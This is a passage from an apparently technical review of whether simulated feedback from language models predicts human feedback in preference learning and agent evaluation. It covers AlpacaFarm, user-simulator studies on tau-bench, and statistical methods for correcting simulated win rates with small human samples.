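| Expert iteration | Yes | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | No | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (starting point) | No | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Yes | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | No | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 11.3% | 6.5% |

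Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 over eleven systems, and the ten pairs of win rates above give the same figure. The formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Two pairs of neighbours swap places, PPO with ChatGPT and the two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA with each other. This makes S equal to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/990, or 0.98.

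A correlation this high is easy to get with systems that range from an untuned language model to GPT-4, because almost any sensible judge could tell those apart. Among the six systems that the team trained, the correlation is 0.94. Two of those six are the fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, which did not use the comparisons at all, so the evidence that feedback methods keep their order comes from the other four. Those four finished in the same order with simulated and human feedback, which would happen by chance once in 24 times.

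The size of the gains transferred less consistently. PPO improved on the starting model by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Best-of-1,024 gained 8.3 points in simulation and 6.4 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation and lowered the human win rate by 6.4 points. A team that relied on the simulation would have picked the best method but misjudged the two weakest.

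The comparison also leaves out methods that might have changed the order. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, tied with PPO in simulation, but the study reports no human result for it. The team dropped two more methods before the human evaluation because both had done badly during development, so the results can't show whether the simulator underrated either one.

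The best settings did not carry over from simulated to human feedback either. PPO penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Dubois and colleagues used a penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They therefore recommend AlpacaFarm for choosing a method, but expect teams to tune the method again with human data. They also note that their instructions were fairly simple, that every trained model started from LLaMA 7B, and that the simulator used models much more capable than the ones being trained.

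### Why agreement with people did not predict learning

Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator, GPT-4 with a single prompt and no randomness. The table compares this simulator with the pool and with people. Agreement is the share of answers that match the majority of three people. Inconsistency is how often one answer differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column shows whether the win rate eventually fell as optimization continued.

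| Source of labels | Agreement with people | Inconsistency | Win rate eventually fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 65% | 10% | No |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 65% | 26% | No |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | about 58% | 43% | Yes |

The figure of 58% follows from the others because if 65% of answers match and a quarter of all answers flip, 57.5% match afterward. The simulator that agreed least with people was the only one that reproduced overoptimization. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell and best-of-1,024 finished well ahead of PPO, whereas with human feedback PPO won by 4.4 points. A team that trusted the single prompt would have chosen the wrong method and kept optimizing for too long.

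Agreement with people failed as a guide because it doesn't distinguish systematic disagreements from random ones. The single GPT-4 prompt disagrees with the human majority on about a third of pairs, but it gives the same answer each time, so a reward model can learn those disagreements. GPT-4 also scores the finished policies, so the disagreements count as correct, and the learned reward contains few errors for best-of-1,024 to exploit.

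Random flips have no pattern for the reward model to learn. With 25% of labels flipped, 10,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. The reward model then makes larger errors, and choosing the response with the highest reward out of 1,024 favours those the model overrates. Gao and colleagues also found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, so noise is not the only cause, but it can determine whether overoptimization appears within the range an experiment covers.

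A fitted reward model that always picks the response with the higher reward could fail in the same way as the single prompt, even if it predicts people's choices as well as another person would.

Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate to make the noisy pool reproduce the pattern seen with human feedback, which weakens its success as evidence. They tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and kept the lowest rate that made win rates fall. The resulting simulator is less consistent than people, while the pool without flips is more consistent. The simulator also flips obvious and close comparisons equally often. The experiment shows that random noise can produce the human pattern, but other kinds of inconsistency might produce it too.

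### Training a model for people on simulated feedback

Even when a method does well in simulation, the model it trains on simulated feedback may not be good. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge the best PPO model trained on the noisy pool's labels. Its win rate was 43%, no better than the 44% of the model it started from. With the simulated judges, PPO had gained ten points. When people judged the other PPO models, the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and the one trained on human labels reached 55%.

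The noisy pool is a better test of methods because it imitates the difficulty of learning from people. The single prompt's clean labels produce a better model, but they hide a problem that appears with human labels.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) address the second purpose by asking which kind of data a team should buy to train a model. They estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $400 therefore buys about 300 human comparisons or 39,000 synthetic ones. They trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

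Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget, up to $1,000. But its benefit levelled off early, and in some cases adding more of it made the model worse. With $13,000 of human data (10,000 comparisons), two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

These results can't show whether a simulated experiment predicts a human one. The human and synthetic datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, and the study compares sources of data, not learning methods. A language model also judged all the results. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with each of two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but both annotators co-wrote the paper.

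Results differed greatly between the human datasets. Training on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, improved the models steadily as the budget grew. Training on SHP, whose preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, left all three models worse than before. A simulator result could therefore hold with feedback from one group of people and fail with another, so a single human replication doesn't settle whether it transfers.

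### Simulated users who answer questions or edit text

Simulating a person is harder when the person has to write something. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested methods they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which GPT-4 interviews a person for five minutes and then predicts their decisions. These decisions were about which articles the person would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

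GPT-4 asked participants yes-or-no questions, asked them open-ended questions, or invented examples for them to judge. For comparison, some participants wrote a description of their preferences. Others, for articles only, judged real articles that the researchers' program drew at random or selected for variety. The study included 388 people, about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

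The team then repeated the interviews with GPT-4 as the user, giving each simulated user a short persona. For articles, the persona described someone's education, job and hobbies. For the bread question, it was an ethical theory such as Kant's, and for email addresses, it was an exact pattern a valid address must follow.

Methods that did better with simulated users generally also did better with people on the article and email-address tasks, but not on the moral question. Li and colleagues suggest that a short persona can't capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. Real participants, for example, weighed hunger, harm to the shop and the thief's motives, while a simulated user with a Kantian persona has only one theory to apply.

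The positive results are based on few methods, at most six for articles and four for email addresses. GPT-4 also generated the questions, the simulated answers and the predictions, so the simulated user may have been unusually easy for it to interpret.

Simulated feedback also leaves out the time and effort that answering takes. The human study gave higher scores to methods that learned in fewer minutes, but a simulated user takes no meaningful time to answer. To compare the two, the team had to rescore the human interviews by the number of questions, up to five. This removes a disadvantage of open-ended questions, which take longer to answer than yes-or-no ones. Participants also rated how mentally demanding each method was, and simulated users give no evidence about that.

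People were less consistent than the personas, too. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A simulated user that follows an exact pattern would not do this. The published version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case that affected the predictions. A participant said that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, but the newer GPT-4o predicted a rejection. With GPT-4o making the predictions, open-ended questions fell behind on email addresses. The ranking can therefore depend on how well the predictor handles careless or ambiguous answers, which a simulation doesn't test if its personas answer clearly and consistently.

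#### Learning a writing style from edits

Simulated and human results conflicted more sharply in Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. In the task, GPT-4o summarises a Wikipedia article, and a user edits the summary to suit an audience. The system tries to learn from the edits so that later summaries need fewer changes. One personalisation method shows GPT-4o the last five summaries, each before and after editing. The other, called rolling preferences, keeps a written list of the user's apparent preferences and updates it after each edit. The baseline ignores the edits. The main measure is how close in meaning the edited summary is to the one GPT-4o wrote.

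In the simulation, GPT-4o also simulated the user, across 20 articles and four audiences. Both personalisation methods beat the baseline after one edited example but did not improve further.

Gröner and Chiou then ran a shorter version with people, using ten articles and two audiences, children watching television and busy managers. Of the 76 people they recruited, 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged. Among the remaining 30, only the group using rolling preferences improved significantly between the first and last summaries.

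Gröner and Chiou doubt even that result. Everyone in the rolling-preferences group seemed to have edited by deleting sentences, with little or no rewording. This method also made people wait longer for each summary, which may have driven away more careful participants. They conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

The human experiment is too small to show that the methods don't work. The rolling-preferences group had eight people, and the group using edited examples had 13. With 13 people, a test like the one used would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the improvement were at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Excluding people who left the first summary unchanged lowers the starting score in every group, which makes later improvement easier to find. The measure also can't distinguish an excellent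 summary from one the user didn't bother to edit.

The edits are clearer evidence against the simulator. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) when GPT-4o edited them, compared with 88 when people did. GPT-4o also tended to rewrite summaries that were already suitable, unless it was first asked in a separate prompt whether they needed editing. Its style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, so one example was enough to learn it. This would explain why the simulation exaggerated the size and speed of the improvement.

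### What transferred

The table summarizes the results on ranking, effect size and curve shape. The ranking results cover only a few methods per study. None of the five studies used both simulated and human feedback to compare rules for choosing which pairs of language-model responses to ask about, so they leave open whether savings like the one Asghari and colleagues found in simulation would hold when people give the feedback.

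| Study and simulator | Ranking of methods | Size of effect | Shape of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: true reward | Not tested | Partly: human labels were usually worth half as much to as much, sometimes more | Mostly, but learning stalled on Qbert |
| Metcalf and colleagues: true reward | Not tested | Yes until the last round of labels, then no | Yes until the last round of labels, then no |
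| Dubois and colleagues: 13 prompted annotators with 25% flips | Yes, for four methods | Yes for PPO, less so for the others | Yes, with a flip rate chosen to produce it |
| Dubois and colleagues: single GPT-4 prompt | No: best-of-1,024 beat PPO | No | No: win rates never fell |
| Li and colleagues: prompted personas | Yes for articles and email addresses, no for moral reasoning | Not established | Not established |
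| Gröner and Chiou: prompted users | No, though the human sample was small | No | No: simulated users showed an immediate gain that people did not |

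## How can a simulator be checked and corrected with real feedback?

Few teams have the resources to repeat a whole simulated experiment with people, but many can collect a few hundred or a few thousand human answers. They can use these to find where the simulator goes wrong and to correct the scores it produces. Their conclusions depend on whether they compare individual answers, the overall distribution of answers, or whole interactions, because a simulator can match people on one of these but not another.

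| Level of check | What researchers compare | What a pass supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | The simulator's answer and a person's answer to the same question | Predictions of choices on similar items | Averages, if the errors favour one method |
| Distributions | Shares, averages and spreads over many answers | Estimates for the same population and the same kind of text | Individual answers, and answers about new kinds of text |
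| Interaction | Whole conversations or training runs, and how they end | Conclusions about similar systems and users | Results for different systems or users |

### Single answers

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual annotators' answers. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgements about pairs of chatbot replies, choosing either reply or "neutral". Half the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators also explained their reasoning aloud while watching a replay of their work. A language model then used up to eight of an annotator's judgements as examples to predict others by the same person.

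He and colleagues' recommended setup, which includes the spoken reasoning, matched 58.1% of judgements on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Without examples, the same model matched 48.2% and 50.0%, and random guessing would match a third. Averaged over all the models and kinds of examples tested, though, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. The method did capture some individual taste. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, it matched that annotator's answer about 36% of the time. A perfect predictor of the majority's answer would never match in these cases.

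He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study has no upper limit on agreement to compare these figures with. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that did measure people's consistency. Researchers built simulated versions of 1,000 people from in-depth interviews and had the real people answer the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulated versions predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own.

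A simulator can agree with people on most individual comparisons and still get the average win rate wrong. Suppose people prefer each of two methods to a reference model exactly half the time. The simulator matches people on 90% of comparisons for both methods, but all its mistakes favour the longer response. If one method's responses are always longer than the reference model's and the other's are always shorter, their simulated win rates are 60% and 40%, a 20-point gap between methods that people like equally.

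Hullman and colleagues cite a similar result, in which researchers used labels with 90% accuracy to estimate the strength of a relationship. The estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept such checks for exploratory work, such as deciding which of several designs to try with people, but not for confirming a result.

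### Distributions of answers

Many experiments need the simulator to be right only on average. Researchers can check this by comparing the shares, averages and spreads of simulated and real feedback, without checking agreement on individual items. But a simulator can easily pass this check for the wrong reasons. If people choose the newer model's response 60% of the time, a simulator that ignores the texts and picks that response with probability 0.6 will match that share, but a learner would gain nothing from its answers.

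A comparison of simulated and human results can also look good when researchers check only the effects they expect to find. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that used language models to rerun 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. The simulated effects were larger on average, and several other studies have found that simulated answers vary less than human ones. In a test of learning methods, both errors would make an improvement look larger and more certain than it would be with people.

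*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulators with 897 paid participants, who held 4,146 conversations with a clothes-shopping assistant. The first simulator had only a written prompt, the second also received three similar real conversations at each turn, and the third was a language model fine-tuned on the real conversations. On most measures, such as the length of a conversation or how often the user accepted a recommendation, the two simulators that used real conversations were closer to people. Both still differed measurably from people, whereas separate groups of participants did not differ from each other.

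Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones. It was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. The simulator's failure to pass as human is hard to interpret, because its vocabulary may have little to do with the preferences it expresses. A simulator could also write just like a person and still choose the wrong products.

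### Behaviour over an interaction

Preference-learning methods produce new text as they improve, so the most relevant check is whether a simulator still behaves like people when the system it faces changes. Meshi and colleagues tested this by giving some participants a deliberately unhelpful and confusing assistant. They then had simulators built only from conversations with a helpful assistant talk to the confusing one. These simulators expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as the real participants had. The simulator that was only prompted adapted less realistically. The experiment covers one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop, but researchers could copy its design for preference data by fitting a simulator to comparisons of some models' responses and testing it on comparisons of another model's responses.

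The participants also rated their own satisfaction. Other people who read the transcripts guessed these ratings poorly (Kendall's tau of about 0.16), and a language model did no better (0.17), but the readers and the model agreed much more closely with each other (0.58). A team that checked a simulator against outside readers could therefore report good agreement even though neither reflected what users felt, so the human answers should come from the users themselves.

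#### Lost in Simulation

Tau-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as returning an order, from a customer played by a language model. A program marks a task as a success if the final database is correct and the agent gave the required information. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate over 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

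They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, so simulated success on these tasks averaged 50%. Success with US participants was 45.2%. Errors at individual difficulty levels were larger and went in both directions. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with 39.0%.

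Chance may explain part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks in this group were probably easier than they appeared. Chance is less likely to explain the error in the 60% group. The average success rate over all retail tasks was 67.8% with the same simulated customer, so this group's rate would be more likely to rise than fall in new simulated runs.

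The errors also differed between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and human success, averaged across the difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but only because errors at different difficulty levels cancelled out.

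#### Mind the Sim2Real Gap

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 tau-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

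The study combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The human comparison shows how much mismatch to expect from chance and ordinary differences between people. On a measure of task success similar to the one Seshadri and colleagues used, groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points. General-purpose simulators in the main results differed from people by 9.6 to 17.2 points, so on this measure the best of them matched people nearly as well as another group of people did, even though their manner was unrealistic.

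Correcting one part of a simulator's behaviour can make another worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but in a trial with 50 tasks its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its errors in task success grew. They also found that people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. A simulator that reproduces the benchmark's success rate may therefore still not reflect what users think of the agent.

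Both studies focus on one agent at a time, so they show that a simulated success rate can be wrong, but not whether simulators rank competing agents incorrectly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

### Simulators that share an error

Several simulators can agree on a wrong result, so researchers with few human answers risk being misled if they rely on agreement instead. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) used six language models to simulate survey respondents in 12 countries and compared their answers to 60 questions with real answers from each country. Errors shared by all six simulators accounted for 58% of the total variance in their errors. If every simulator predicts that 60% of people will choose an option and the true figure is 45%,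 comparing the simulators with each other will not reveal the 15-point error.

Disagreement was still useful as a warning. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than ten percentage points. For differences between two countries, a wrong estimate showed more disagreement than an acceptable one 87% of the time, where 50% would mean disagreement was uninformative. Low disagreement was a much less reliable sign that an estimate was acceptable. Even after excluding the fifth of these estimates with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining estimates with a clear verdict were wrong.

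Shared errors affect differences less than they affect single figures. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's figure from another's. The average error was 19.9 points for a single country's figure and 16.6 points for a difference. Similarly, if a simulator overrates two learning methods by the same amount, the gap between them will be correct. Researchers need to test whether the amounts are the same, because the methods may differ in the feature the simulator overrates, as in the example of long and short responses.

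### Prompted and fitted simulators

Most of the simulators in these studies are prompted language models, not models fitted to human answers. Some of their faults don't apply to a fitted reward model, which returns only a choice or a probability and so cannot be too polite or reveal too much at once. Other faults probably carry over. A reward model fitted to pooled answers will tend to be most accurate for the groups that supplied most of them. Reward models built on the same base model or dataset can share errors, as Zerhoudi's simulators did. And any kind of simulator can be highly accurate on single answers but still biased towards one method.

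Direct comparisons suggest that fitting helps, though the evidence is mixed. Fitting made simulators more realistic in the shopping study. On tau-bench, four models specialised for user simulation or humanlike behaviour did no better than general-purpose ones, but most were small models that struggled to follow the task instructions, and none had been fitted to tau-bench conversations.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fitted simulators to about 130,000 real chatbot conversations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to people's actual messages, was between 3.1 and 4.1 for the fitted simulators and between 13.4 and 17.5 for prompted models of the same sizes. This is good evidence that the fitted simulators predict people's wording better.

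The evidence about simulators' judgements is weaker. Naous and colleagues also tested whether simulators complained about a chatbot's answer when real users did, and a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified which messages, real and simulated, counted as complaints. The reference satisfaction ratings in this test came from Gemini too, not from users. Establishing which simulator judges more like a person requires ratings from people themselves.

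### Correcting a win rate with a small human sample

A biased simulator can still help researchers to estimate a win rate if they measure the bias. They have the simulator judge a large set of comparisons, then have both the simulator and people judge a smaller random sample of the same kind. The average difference on the smaller sample estimates the simulator's bias, and they add it to the large simulated average:

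corrected win rate = simulated win rate + average of (human answer − simulated answer).

Suppose the simulator gives a new model a win rate of 62% over 10,000 comparisons. On 400 further comparisons, the simulator chooses the new model 61% of the time and people choose it 55% of the time. The corrected win rate is 62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, however poor the simulator is. The quality of the simulator affects only the precision. If p is the simulated win rate over N comparisons, D is the share of the n shared comparisons on which the simulator and the person differ, and b is the average difference between them, then

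variance = p(1 − p)/N + (D − b²)/n.

With 75% agreement, D is 0.25 and the variance is 0.62 × 0.38/10,000 + (0.25 − 0.06²)/400, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 400 human answers alone give the same standard error, so adding the 10,000 simulated comparisons doesn't make the estimate more precise. With 90% agreement, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, the same as for about 940 human answers alone.

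| Simulator's agreement with people | Human answers alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 75% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

The last column shows a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the simulator a weight, λ, that depends on how useful it is:

tuned win rate = human average + λ × (simulated average over the large set − simulated average over the shared set).

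A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. At 75% agreement, the best weight in this example is about 0.5, so the estimate is 55% + 0.5 × (62% − 61%) = 55.5%. Because the weight can fall to 0, a poor simulator does no harm apart from small errors in estimating the weight.

A simulator can't reach 90% agreement with people on most preference data, because people don't agree with each other nearly that often. Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same simulator by using its probabilities instead of drawing answers from them. Suppose people choose the new model 75% of the time in half of the comparisons and 25% of the time in the rest, and the simulator knows these probabilities exactly. With drawn answers, the plain correction has a standard error of 3.1 points, worse than the 2.5 points from people's answers alone, because the draws add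 noise. Using the probabilities lowers the standard error to 2.2 points.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured how many human answers the tuned correction saves. The share saved equals the square of the correlation between human and simulated answers, so a team can estimate it from a small pilot. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 and the best reward model without further training each saved 12.2%. Fine-tuning another reward model on Arena votes raised its saving from 8.3% to 24.8%, even though none of those votes involved the model under evaluation. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons, the same fine-tuned model saved 12.6%. Fitting a simulator to human answers helped, but people still had to supply at least three quarters of the answers.

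### What the correction leaves out

The correction applies only to the people and texts in the human sample. On the 18 tau-bench tasks, simulated success averaged 50%. Correcting this figure with data from speakers of Standard American English would give 50.6%, about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Researchers who want results for several groups need shared answers from each group, and they need to choose the shared comparisons at random. If they pick only pairs that are difficult for the simulator, they will measure its bias only on those pairs.

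Reusing an old correction is riskier than measuring a new one. Zerhoudi used seven countries to estimate the simulators' average error on each survey question, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, so about two thirds remained. Similarly, a team that measures a simulator's bias on one model's responses and reuses the correction for the next model might remove only part of the error.

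A more basic limitation is that the correction adjusts only the score of a finished model and cannot undo the effects of training on simulated answers. Those answers can change which questions the learner selects, the reward it fits and the responses it generates. In AlpacaFarm, for example, a correction could have recovered the 43% win rate that people gave the PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels, but it could not have revealed the 55% they gave the PPO model trained on human labels.

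A team can detect some problems with a simulated comparison by having people answer a random sample of the questions each method selects during training. If the simulator's answers are much less accurate for one method's questions than for another's, the comparison between the methods is doubtful. This check doesn't show what either method would have learned from people. To find out, the team has to train each method on human answers at least once, perhaps with far fewer labels than in the simulation.

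### How many human comparisons confirm a small gap?

Suppose a simulation shows that one method's win rate is 3 points higher than another's, and a team wants to confirm this with people. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of independent human comparisons needed for each method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

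where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. For win rates near 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.5/0.0009, or about 4,400 per method. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimate, the 8,800 comparisons would cost about $11,400. Larger gaps are much cheaper to confirm, because the number falls with the square of the gap. A 10-point gap needs only about 390 comparisons per method.

The tuned correction would reduce the 4,400 comparisons per method to about 3,300 if it worked as well as in the best result on Chatbot Arena. Comparing the two methods' responses directly would need fewer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the methods win 50% and 53% of comparisons against the same reference, the better one wins 53% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing 53% from 50% takes about 2,200 comparisons in total, a quarter of the original total. This reduction depends on the formula, though, and if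 preferences contain cycles, the direct comparison may not match the gap against the reference.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. A thousand answers from ten people, or many answers about the same few prompts, provide less information than the same number of independent answers. The figures also apply only to two particular trained models, and the same method can produce a better or worse model each time it runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, almost as large as the gap the team wants to confirm. More comparisons of the same two models can't reduce this variation, so the team has to train each method several times. If the methods choose their own questions, every new run also needs its own human labels.
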